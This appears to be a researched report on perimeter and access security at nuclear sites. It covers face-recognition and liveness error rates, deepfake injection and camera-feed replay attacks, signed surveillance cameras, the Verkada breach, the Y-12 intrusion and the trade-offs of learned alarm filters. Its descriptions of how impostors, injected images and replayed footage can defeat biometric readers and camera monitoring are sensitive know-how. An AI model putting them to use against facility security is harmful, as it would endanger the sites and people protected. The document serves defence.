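Learned components could introduce such a cause in several ways. Two cameras may use the same neural network, or networks adapted from the same public one. An update may reach every zone on the same night. In a fused system, one algorithm processes all the sensors' reports, so an error in how it scores movement could cancel several correct detections. The operator is another shared element if the same person assesses the alarms from both layers.

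The NRC recommends combining sensors that work on different principles, since an intruder then has to defeat both at once. This does help, but separate tests of each layer cannot establish how much, because thirty successes with one sensor and thirty with another do not show how often the two fail together. The 99% figure depends on assuming that they fail independently. To support it directly, testers would have to send 299 intruders past both layers, about 240 more than in the two separate tests combined, and find that at least one layer detected each of them.

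Few sites will make 299 crossings, but joint tests can concentrate on the causes of failure that seem most likely to affect both layers. Testers can attempt both layers in the same storm, in the same clothing and after the same update, and record the result from each. If they make 59 attempts under one such condition and at least one layer detects every attempt, they could put the chance of both layers failing under that condition below 5%. Until a site has such results, its path analysis should include a common-cause term and show how the answer changes as that term varies, perhaps from 1% to 10%. For the two layers above, the combined detection probability would then fall from 0.98 to 0.89.

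## Face recognition at the gate

Anyone who climbs the fence is an intruder, but hundreds of people legitimately walk through the gate every day, and an adversary may try to pass as one of them. Biometric readers make impersonation harder. The best public evidence on face readers comes from US government tests. Most of these tests cover identity checks done on a phone, so the results apply only partly to a guarded gate.

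### What nuclear sites have used

Most published examples from nuclear sites are hand geometry readers, which measure the size and shape of the hand. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, officers used to store photo badges at the gate, hand them out as people arrived and compare each photo with the badge's owner. The NRC's *Forwards EA & FONSI re application for exemption dtd 940928* records a 1994 application to control unescorted access instead with hand geometry, which makes a lost badge much less useful to anyone who finds it.

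Canada's Gentilly-2 station, since closed, had hand readers at its turnstiles and at the boundaries of radiological zones, according to Professional Security's *Nuclear Biometric*. Security Today's *Biometrics Protecting Construction Site Of Plutonium Storage Facility* (2009) describes readers at Sellafield, England, that combined a card with hand geometry, backed by a photo badge. The readers stored no biometric data and queried an off-site central database whenever someone asked to enter. These accounts are old and do not show how many sites now use face recognition or also ask for a PIN.

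The reader is one check among several. NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the US industry's trade association, also covers officers, metal and explosives detectors, X-ray machines and the observation of behaviour. Workers must also pass a screening programme before they receive unescorted access. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants*, the programme aims to provide high assurance that they are trustworthy and reliable.

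### From a face to a decision

When a new worker enrols, someone checks his identity and photographs him. A neural network converts the picture into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. At the gate, a camera takes a new picture, and the software computes a second template and scores how similar it is to the first. The gate opens if the score exceeds a threshold.

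In a false match, the system accepts an impostor because his template is close enough to an enrolled person's. In a false non-match, it rejects the right person, perhaps because of new glasses or poor light. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

A badge improves accuracy because the system then compares the face with only the badge owner's template. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the site has 1,000 enrolled workers. An impostor with a stolen badge has a 0.01% chance of matching its owner's template. If the system instead searched all 1,000 templates, his chance of matching at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

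The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested software that matches a selfie to the photograph on an identity document. In its first round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, nine of 16 systems rejected the right person less than 1% of the time, while the worst matched nobody, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all of DHS's thresholds in the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and five met its stricter goals. Face recognition at a gate should be more accurate, because it can use a good enrolment photograph instead of the small picture on a driving licence.

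In the rally, selfie matching rejected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. A threshold set for one false match in 10,000 should produce about that result. But impostors demographically similar to their target fooled the median system about 11 times as often, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, and only seven of the 16 systems kept an acceptable false match rate against such impostors. An adversary who can choose among 1,000 workers will impersonate one who looks like him, and an elevenfold increase would raise his chance with the stolen badge to about 1 in 900.

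### Masks, photographs and screens

An impostor can also show the camera a copy of the right face. This is a presentation attack, and the usual defence is liveness detection, which tries to tell a living face from a mask, a photograph or a screen. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for it:

APCER = attacks classified as genuine ÷ all attacks

BPCER = genuine attempts classified as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

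The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures how often the system misses an attack, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures how often it turns away an honest user.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured both rates for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all still images. NIST used five of the types to test impersonation. It named only the types that several developers' software could detect well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to specific attacks.

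| Impersonation attack | Attacks missed when the system refuses 1% of genuine users | Genuine users refused when the system misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, filling the view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 20% |

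Each figure comes from the best algorithm for that attack and setting. No single algorithm achieved them all, so a site that buys one product should expect worse results on some rows. The zero miss rate for silicone masks is based on only 207 images. Even if these were independent attempts, a true miss rate as high as 1.4% would be plausible at 95% confidence.

All the algorithms made more errors when the photograph or screen filled the view, which suggests that they partly relied on its edges or the hands holding it. A gate camera should therefore capture more than the face. Ngan and colleagues also combined the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination outperformed the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack.

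### The cost of strictness at a shift change

Suppose 600 workers arrive within half an hour, and an officer needs two minutes to check each person the liveness software refuses. At a BPCER of 1%, the software refuses six workers, and one officer can check them in 12 minutes. At that setting, the best algorithm for the Type 1 attack misses 7% of attempts. Reducing the misses to 1% raises the BPCER to 6.9%, so the software refuses 41 workers and the site needs three officers to check them within the half hour. For the Type 4 attack, reducing the misses to 1% results in 120 refusals, and the site needs eight officers.

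Allowing a second try reduces the number of workers wrongly refused. If errors were independent, only 0.069², or about 0.5%, of workers would fail the strict Type 1 check twice, or about three people out of 600. An attacker's chance of success would rise only from 1% to 2%. But glasses or bad light that cause one refusal will often cause the next, so a second try would help less than this. A site could measure the actual reduction by recording both attempts during a trial.

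Even if the system refused only 1% of entries, a site with 600 entries a day would see about 2,190 refusals a year, nearly all of them of honest workers. Officers who come to assume that refusals are machine errors may let through someone they should stop. A lenient setting whose refusals are carefully checked could therefore be safer than a strict one that officers routinely override.

### Tests with live users

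NIST used stored images, while DHS brought people to a test facility in Maryland. Some of the systems DHS tested were active, meaning the user has to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Passive systems analyse the picture or video alone. In the first demonstration, 660 people took part and testers made over 1,200 attacks. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users. Active systems failed 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. The median passive system refused no genuine users. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack.

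Active checks in that demonstration took about 22 to 40 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Getting the 600 workers through in half an hour would require eight readers at 22 seconds per person, or 14 at 40 seconds. Walk-through systems suit a gate better. In 2022 the best combination of camera and software identified 97% of people in groups, taking under two seconds per person, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. At that rate, an officer would still have to check 18 of the 600.

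The 2025 rally covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, from Paravision, met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Under the worst combination of phone and attack, several passive systems missed at least 80% of attacks, and one missed all of them.

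In September 2026, DHS reported that the median system detected the most successful attack in only 53% of presentations. In the earlier demonstration, the median system detected 98% of attacks with screens and printouts. The two figures describe different attacks, so they do not show that liveness detection got worse. A capable adversary will look for the most successful attack, so 53% is the better guide for a nuclear site.

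The type of attack also affects which product does best. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, Aware said that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, while its passive system blocked every attack in class C. A buyer would want to know how each did in the other classes. DHS hides vendors' names by default, including in the next round, which runs into 2027, so a site has to ask its supplier which results are the supplier's.

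### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

An injection attack feeds a false image into the system after the camera. The image may be a deepfake, a synthetic picture or video made to look like someone else. Liveness software that looks for the edge of a photograph or the texture of a mask may not detect it. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports a talk by Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory, who said that injection can happen in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way to the remote service that makes the decision. He also said that vendors disagree about how much of this path they are responsible for.

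In a remote check, the applicant usually owns the phone or computer, so he controls much of that path from the start. Video interviews have the same weakness. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* reports a DHS warning that popular meeting platforms let a participant replace the real camera with a virtual one without the others knowing.

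At a guarded gate, the site owns the camera, the cable and the computer. To interfere with the system, an attacker would have to tamper with the reader in front of an officer, break into the network behind it, or recruit someone with access. An attacker inserting false footage into a surveillance network likewise has to reach the data path. A system like Sellafield's, which queries an off-site database, has a longer path to protect. The stored templates need as much protection as the images.

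Remote enrolment could undo much of this advantage. If an impostor enrols his own face under another person's name, the gate will match him to that false record each time he arrives. Neither a stricter threshold nor a better liveness check would help, because his own live face matches the enrolled one. A site that holds its early interviews by video can still prevent this by enrolling each worker in person and checking original documents.

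### Evidence for the safeguards

Public test evidence for liveness detection is strongest for attacks that use ordinary photographs and screens. A laboratory certificate may add little to that evidence. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a test of one product with 100 sophisticated attacks and 40 genuine attempts by eight people. Even if the product had accepted all 40, its rate of rejecting genuine attempts as attacks (BPCER) could plausibly be 7%, which would mean 42 refusals at the shift change.

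Trusted capture hardware addresses injection by giving the system evidence that an image came from a real camera. NIST's 2025 guidelines for remote identity checks require technical controls for this purpose and recommend device attestation, in which a device proves its identity and condition. Laboratory results are promising. In one test, software from Idemia resisted all 900 attempts across ten kinds of false media and rejected two of 300 genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. If testers divided the attempts evenly, they tried each kind 90 times, and the true success rate for any one kind could still plausibly be as high as 3.3%.

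In another test, an Innovatrics product missed no attacks and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* quotes the company's Stiglic as saying that "no single check decides the outcome", because a server weighs evidence from the device, the image and the session together. Fewer than a dozen vendors have announced independent tests to the European specification, and the US laboratory accreditation programme does not yet cover such testing.

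These products have to work on devices that an attacker may control, while a nuclear site can install its own reader, seal it and authenticate its connection to the computer. The NRC already expects the supervision of perimeter sensor lines to defeat the playback of recorded signals, and a camera at the gate needs similar protection. The site could choose a camera that measures depth or uses near-infrared light, but NIST's evaluation did not cover such cameras, so its error rates do not apply to them. DHS found that most errors in its 2022 walk-through tests came from the camera, which is a good reason to test the exact reader a site will install.

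None of these tests measured a badge, PIN and face together, so the benefit of a second factor mostly has to be calculated. Suppose an impostor has a stolen badge and a copy of its owner's face that always matches the template and passes the liveness check 47% of the time, the median miss rate for the most successful attack in the rally. If the reader also requires a randomly chosen four-digit PIN and allows three guesses, his chance of passing it falls to 0.47 × 0.0003, or about 1 in 7,000. But if he watched the owner type the PIN before stealing the badge, his chance is back at 47%. The officer at the gate is then the remaining safeguard, and none of these tests measured how often an officer would notice a good mask.

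## False footage in security camera feeds

When a fence sensor raises an alarm, the operator usually checks a camera picture to see whether anyone is there. If false footage shows an empty zone while someone crosses it, the operator will probably log a false alarm, and the probability of detection falls towards zero even though the sensor responds as often as before.

An intruder can cover a camera or turn it away, so that its feed is real but no longer shows the intended area. A frozen picture repeats a single frame. Replayed footage is a real recording from the same camera, presented as live. Generated footage is video that software creates to resemble the camera's view. Operators may soon notice a black screen, but a frozen or replayed picture looks much like a live one at a fence where nothing moves for hours.

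### The Verkada breach

In March 2021, an intruder broke into the systems of Verkada, a US company that sells internet-connected security cameras to schools, hospitals and other organisations. The following details are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The intruder took over a support account with the highest privileges, which gave him access to live video from more than 150,000 customer cameras. He viewed thousands of them, some for over 90 minutes, copied archived video and floor plans of customers' sites, and ran commands on some of the cameras. Verkada learned of the breach only when a news organisation the intruder had contacted asked for comment.

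Verkada describes a smaller breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports the company's position that there is no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras owned by 97 customers. Both accounts could be right if some of those customers were large. However, a lack of evidence means less when a company keeps poor records, and the complaint alleges that Verkada had no centralised logging. After an earlier intrusion in December 2020, investigators could not tell whether anyone had taken data from the affected server because the logs had gaps. Operators of a nuclear site with similar gaps would not know which recordings to trust after a breach.

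The complaint does not describe any altered footage in the breach. Access to live video would still help an adversary at a nuclear site, because it shows where the guards are and how they react to an alarm. The commands are more worrying, since someone who controls a camera's software may be able to change the footage it sends, but they do not prove that this intruder could have done so.

A single account also gave access to every customer's cameras, which made it a common cause of failure on a very large scale. A nuclear site avoids that exposure if it keeps its cameras on its own network, out of reach of any supplier's account. However, anyone who takes over one of the site's own administrator accounts could still reach all its cameras at once.

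### What generation adds to replay

Replaying old footage requires no artificial intelligence. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes an automated version, in which a compromised camera replaces its live picture and sound with an earlier recording when someone comes into view, so the operator continues to see and hear a quiet scene. The intruder must already control the camera, and the Verkada breach makes such access plausible.

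A recording played in place of the live feed has to match current conditions to go unnoticed. If it is an hour old, the shadows point the wrong way, and it may show dry ground during a shower or leave out a vehicle that has since parked there. An operator can also test the feed by switching on a floodlight or asking a guard to walk through the zone and raise an arm, since a recording will not show the change.

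Software that generates video could in principle fake details such as the current weather, moving shadows and a guard who raises an arm when asked. But an intruder who crosses a fence in ten seconds needs only ten seconds of footage showing empty ground, and a recording made a few minutes earlier would match the light and weather almost perfectly. Generated video is more useful when the deception has to last longer or when an operator actively tests the picture.

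Video generation is improving. The IAEA's workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) lists high-quality video among the outputs of current models, but it treats deepfakes as a source of disinformation and does not discuss false camera feeds. A high-quality short clip is weak evidence that a model could imitate a particular fence camera for an hour, matching its lens, noise and compression, and respond to an operator's requests within seconds. Laboratories already test identity checks against injected deepfakes, but those fakes need to show only one face for a short time. A site could measure its exposure by showing operators a mixture of live, replayed and generated footage during drills and recording how often and how quickly they noticed the false footage.

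Forensic software looks for traces of forgery that operators cannot see. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a review, cites methods that search for duplicated frames and others that use sensor pattern noise, the slight, permanent differences between the pixels of an image sensor. Random noise makes each live frame slightly different from the last, so exact repeats suggest a frozen or replayed picture. A search for duplicates would miss generated frames, which have no original to match, but these may lack the camera's pattern noise. Replayed footage from the same camera has the correct pattern noise, so a site would need both methods. Heavy compression can weaken the traces that both methods use.

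### Detecting a covered or moved camera

Software can also watch for tampering with the camera itself. Pan (2019), in *Physical Integrity Attack Detection of Surveillance Camera*, trained neural networks on video from two cameras in moving trains. One network receives a sequence with a frame missing and reconstructs that frame from the others. The software then calculates

error = average over all pixels of (reconstructed value − actual value)²

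and raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. A second network predicts the next frame from earlier ones and applies the same test. Pan simulated each kind of tampering 20 times by editing recorded frames, and mixed these with about 7,830 normal cases.

| Simulated tampering | Caught by reconstruction | False alarms | Caught by prediction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View blacked out | 20 of 20 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 5 |
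| Zoom changed | 20 of 20 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 5 |
| Focus blurred | 10 of 20 | 7 | 18 of 20 | 5 |
| View shifted sideways | 19 of 20 | 2 | 19 of 20 | 7 |

Pan favours reconstruction, which did better than prediction on three of the four tests by his combined measure of missed events and false alarms. But prediction caught 77 of the 80 events and reconstruction only 69, so operators most concerned about missed tampering might prefer prediction. A plain autoencoder, similar in principle to the one Lohani and colleagues tried on the i-LIDS footage, caught only four.

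Even 20 successes out of 20 show only that the detection rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. The low false alarm rates could still produce many alarms. If a site checked each camera once a second, one error in 7,833 checks would produce 11 false alarms a day per camera, and five errors in the same number of checks would produce 55. Real tampering usually lasts for several checks, so requiring several failed checks in a row would remove many of the false alarms but delay detection by a few seconds.

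The simulated events were also abrupt, and nobody tampered with a real camera. A careful adversary might turn a camera slowly, or place a photograph of the empty scene in front of it, which would change the picture far less than a black mask. A frozen picture would probably pass both tests, because each frame matches those around it. A replay would probably pass too, except perhaps at the moment it begins.

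### Cameras that sign their pictures

The IAEA has a harder version of this problem because its cameras stand inside facilities run by the organisations it inspects. Its safeguards inspectors check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and the cameras watch places such as spent fuel ponds for months between visits. An organisation that wanted to falsify the footage would therefore have plenty of time and control of the building. In 2016 the IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

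The IAEA's current camera model, the Next Generation Surveillance System, signs each image digitally. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the image, which changes if even one pixel changes, and uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. Older systems often used one shared key for signing and checking, so anyone who could check an image could also forge one. According to an IAEA equipment guide from about 2011, the public key method lets the agency share a camera with the host country or another inspectorate without further authentication measures.

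A signature is only as secure as the key used to make it. In an ordinary network camera, an intruder who takes over the software might also be able to use the key to sign false pictures. The IAEA's design puts the image sensor, the key and the critical electronics in a sealed core that reacts to attempts to open it. Other companies can replace parts outside the core without affecting the authenticity of the images.

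The signature check does not depend on how realistic a false image looks, so even a perfect forgery inserted after the sealed core lacks a valid signature. This matters because the technology long predates convincing generated video. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) dated it to around 2007 and expected the agency to need new cameras from 2025.

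Signing cannot keep a camera running, however. In June 2022, Iran removed two of the agency's cameras from a nuclear facility, as The Algemeiner's *Iran Removes Two IAEA Surveillance Cameras From Nuclear Facility* (2022) reported from state television. The inspectors knew they had lost the pictures, but signatures could not show them what happened afterwards. At a power plant, a guard should go to the zone when a picture is lost, as they would if a sensor line were cut.

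The same cameras would not be enough at a nuclear site's fence, because they take still pictures, at most one a second according to the equipment guide, and a runner might appear in only two or three of them before leaving the zone. An alarm station would also have to check signatures immediately and decide what to do about failures, whereas inspectors can check them after the event. If 20 cameras each sent ten frames a second and transmission errors spoiled one frame in a million, about 17 checks would fail each day. Requiring three failures in a row would remove nearly all of these and delay the response by a fraction of a second. ONVIF, an industry body for network cameras, has developed a standard for signing video in the camera, so signing is no longer confined to specialised equipment.

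### Proof that the picture is current

A recording of signed video still has valid signatures, so the signed data must also include the time or a frame number to expose a replay. For stronger protection, the alarm station can send the camera a random number to sign with the next frame, since an earlier recording could not contain that number.

All of these checks apply to the data, so they can't show whether the scene is real. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 Sandia paper, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out that someone could place a photograph in front of the lens. The camera would record it, add the correct time and sign the result. A clock in the scene would be little help, because its owner can set it.

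One proposed way to detect false footage is to shine light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and check that the same pattern appears in the picture. The researchers' bench model has four lights of different colours, two of them in the near infrared. If each is randomly on or off, there are 16 combinations per frame, and an old recording would match five frames in a row about once in a million attempts. This calculation assumes that the camera can always distinguish the colours. In the experiment, a blue spot was visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room. The researchers had not yet automated the check or synchronised the lights with the camera, and detecting the light on a fence in sunlight would be much harder.

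The light pattern defeats ordinary replay, but someone who controlled the camera's output and could still see the live picture might copy the spots into generated footage. Signing the video beside the sensor would prevent this, because the generated footage would not have a valid signature. The two methods therefore work much better together than separately.

A simpler test of the same kind, which Pan attributes to Valente and Cardenas, is to place a changing code in front of the camera, but this works only while the code is visible. The IAEA's equipment guide also lists a laser range finder, then under development, to counter tampering in front of the lens. It could detect a photograph held close to the camera because the distance would be wrong. Baldwin and colleagues also suggest pointing cameras at each other, so that one records anyone who approaches another. This needs no new technology,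 but it fails if the intruder can falsify both pictures.

### Protected lines and other sensors

A site can supervise the line between the camera and the alarm station. Under the NRC's draft guide, supervision of sensor lines should defeat playback, signals synthesised outside the system, and the substitution of identical equipment. For sites with the most sensitive nuclear material, one accepted method is encryption with a key of at least 128 bits. Encryption alone does not stop playback, because a recorded message is still correctly encrypted when someone sends it again, so the message must also contain a time or counter. These provisions are for alarm signals, but a site could apply them to video. They would not expose a compromised camera, because its false pictures would travel over a line that had not been tampered with.

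Sensors that do not share the camera's network provide a separate check on the footage. The IAEA often uses two devices to monitor a route by which someone could remove material, so that no single fault or act of tampering should defeat both. If radar at a fence detects a moving object where the video shows bare ground, the mismatch should count as an alarm. The check fails if both sets of data pass through a computer that the intruder controls.

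Sending a guard to look does not depend on the video, but it is slow, and a site cannot do it for every alarm. Suppose each of 20 zones has two different sensors, and each sensor produces two harmless alarms a day at random. Checking every alarm would take 29,200 trips a year. By the earlier formula for an AND gate, both sensors in a given zone would respond within the same minute only about once a year. The site could therefore send a guard whenever both sensors in a zone respond and the picture looks empty, which would take about 20 trips a year, plus more in storms. If each sensor independently catches 90% of intruders, 18% of intruders would set off only one sensor, and the site would still rely on the video to detect them.

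## Alarm operators who see too much or too little

At about 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way into the most heavily guarded part of the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Sensors raised alarms, but nobody stopped the activists before they reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hammered on its wall.

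In this case, which involved no learned filter, an operator received a correct alarm and did nothing useful with it. Developers hope filters will prevent this failure, but a filter can also stop a correct alarm from reaching the operator.

### The Y-12 intrusion

The fullest public account of the breach is the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). It reports that staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building turned a camera towards the zone but did not notice the trespassers it showed, two of whom were already through the outermost fence and cutting the next. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

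When the hammering began, officers assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call. He told investigators he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to surrender.

The fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. A second security feature, which the Inspector General does not name, had also failed. Nobody knew when, because testers checked only that the device was sending a signal. Had it been working, it would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the zone. Officers starting a shift did not know which equipment was broken until they tried to use it.

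The alarm system seems to have worked, but the assessment of its alarms failed. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 15* reports a later statement that Argus, the site's new alarm system, received every alarm that night. Two months earlier, a departmental review had credited the site with a high probability of detecting intruders, but the DOE Office of Inspector General notes that the review covered only the alarm system.

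### How much the nuisance alarms contributed

Y-12's operators were used to harmless alarms. Representative Loretta Sanchez said there were hundreds a day in her statement for the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). Exchange Monitor's *House Lawmakers More Accountability for Y-12 Security Breach Needed* mentions reports of up to 200 a day, or one every seven minutes. Animals caused many of them, and members of Congress heard that the alarms might have "numbed" the guards, according to Oak Ridge Today.

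It is less certain how strongly the false alarms affected the officers. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex penetrated by nun* says investigators concluded that staff had learned from false alarms to ignore the sensors. The Inspector General's 2012 report more cautiously cites a senior security official who thought that complacency may have resulted from false alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look when a camera is broken. The broken camera and the unannounced maintenance work would have hindered even a fully alert officer. Still, silencing an alarm without looking is what one would expect from someone who has learned that animals usually set off the alarms.

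The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that the site spent more than $50 million installing new security software, Argus, but kept its old sensors and wiring. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%. From May 2012 to July 2014, they made up an average of over 35% of the alarms operators handled each month, and operators told the auditors that these alarms kept distracting them.

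The new screens also slowed operators down because the maps were full of irrelevant detail, such as car parks, and the labels differed from the old ones. Before the changeover, the list of known problems had grown to almost 200, 36 of them critical to how the system worked, but managers postponed dealing with them until the system was in service. A site that installs a learned filter could make the same mistake, since the filter also changes the operators' work. Operators need to try the filter and have their objections answered before they depend on it.

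After the intrusion, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, though one repaired camera failed again within days. The department put the guards and the site's management under one contract, and six senior contractor managers retired or lost their posts. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports the site's claims that it had replaced all the perimeter cameras, set a 24-hour standard for critical repairs and significantly reduced false and nuisance alarms. The article gives no alarm rate, and the 2015 audit averages the whole period, so neither shows how large the reduction was. The auditors expected nuisance alarm rates to stay high until the site replaced more of its old equipment.

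A filter that removed alarms caused by animals might have kept the officers more alert, and a classifier on the movable camera might have marked the people whom the officer overlooked. But a classifier on the broken fixed camera would have had no picture to analyze. If its designers had treated "no person found" as grounds for dismissing an alarm, it would have dismissed a correct one. A filter should therefore send the officers every alarm for which it has no usable picture.

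### Why people miss what they rarely see

Operators can miss intruders because intruders are rare, as well as through boredom or poor discipline. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much sooner that a picture contained no tool.

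Later research suggests that when targets are rare, people stop searching earlier and need stronger evidence before they report one. More time per picture helps with the first effect but not necessarily with the second.

Some of the misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they can catch many of these mistakes if they are able to correct their last answer. An alarm station could keep the picture on the screen for a few seconds after the operator closes an alarm, with a button to reopen the alarm. This would not help an operator who never noticed the intruder, as seems to have happened with the movable camera at Y-12.

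Much rarer targets produced a larger effect in an airport baggage screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players apparently adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item, so a rare item could be easy to miss even if illegal items as a group were fairly common.

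Unlike the laboratory volunteers and game players, an alarm operator has training, knows the zone, and looks at a particular picture because a sensor has responded there. A person moving across cleared ground is also easier to see than a tool buried in a cluttered image. These differences should make operators better than the volunteers. But intruders at a real fence are much rarer than targets were even in the 1% condition. In the earlier example of a 20-zone perimeter, operators assess 73,000 nuisance alarms for each intruder, so targets in the experiment were about 730 times as common. The effect probably has the same direction for operators, but a site cannot use the 30% or the 27% as an estimate for its own staff.

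### Trusting an answer and trusting silence

Operators who distrust alarms, as those at Y-12 may have done, need fewer alarms with harmless causes, but if a filter removes these, operators may come to trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, without adequate checking, as when an operator agrees with the label "animal" without studying the picture. Complacency is a related lapse of attention in which someone stops monitoring a system because it has usually worked, as when an operator no longer glances at the cameras between alarms.

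Believing a false alarm has very different consequences from missing a real event because the software raised no alarm. If the software classifies a deer as a person and the operator believes it, guards make an unnecessary trip. That wastes time and may draw them away from a real intruder, but they soon discover the mistake. If the software classifies a person as a deer and suppresses the alarm, nothing prompts anyone to check, and the error may never come to light. Training operators to question the software's classifications does little to prevent the second kind of error, because operators never see the suppressed alarms.

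An imperfect aid can still be useful. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and found that people generally did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. That threshold is a poor test of an alarm filter, because real intrusions are so rare that a filter could dismiss every alarm and still be right far more than 70% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to measure the share of intrusions the filter hides separately from the share of nuisance alarms it removes.

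### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a site has 1,000 nuisance alarms a day, and a filter removes 95% of them but also hides 2% of real intrusions. (A Sandia network discussed earlier labelled 93% of video clips correctly, so these figures are optimistic.) Without the filter, an alarm arrives every 86 seconds on average, and assessing them all at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours a day. With the filter, 50 alarms remain, about one every half hour, and assessing them takes 25 minutes. Operators could spend two minutes on each alarm, replaying the video and looking through a second camera, and still have most of the day free.

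But operators cannot recover the 2% lost to the filter. A later sensor may still detect the intruder, but the guards will have less time to respond. In the earlier example, 90% sensing and 80% correct assessment gave a detection probability of 0.72 at the fence. The filter multiplies this by 0.98, and the table shows the extent to which better assessment can offset the loss.

| Correct assessment of the remaining alarms | Probability of detection with the filter |
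|---|---|
| 80% (no improvement) | 0.71 |
| 81.6% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.88 |

The filter is worthwhile if the rate of correct assessment rises above its old value divided by 0.98. Operators at 80% need to reach only 81.6%, which seems likely if they were overworked. Operators at 95% would need to reach 97%, and at 98% or more no improvement could make up for the loss. A filter therefore helps most at a site like Y-12, where operators were struggling, and least where they already do well. Perfect assessment is also unrealistic, since people searching for a letter T among Ls typically miss it 5% to 10% of the time, even in plain view.

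Intrusions also remain rare among the alarms that get through the filter. If one intrusion occurs every ten years, operators see one for every 3.65 million alarms without the filter and one for about every 186,000 with it. Both rates are far below those in the experiments. The filter gives operators time to look carefully, but it may not change their expectation that every alarm is harmless.

The 2% is also an average. Suppose it comes from a test in which 5% of the intruders crawled, and the filter hid 40% of the crawlers and no one else. The probability of detecting an adversary who crawls then falls from 0.72 to at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, even with perfect operators. At this site, any filter that hides more than 20% of one kind of intrusion makes that kind harder to detect, however attentive the operators become. The site therefore has to check the trade-off for each way of crossing, and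 for intruders who have studied the filter.

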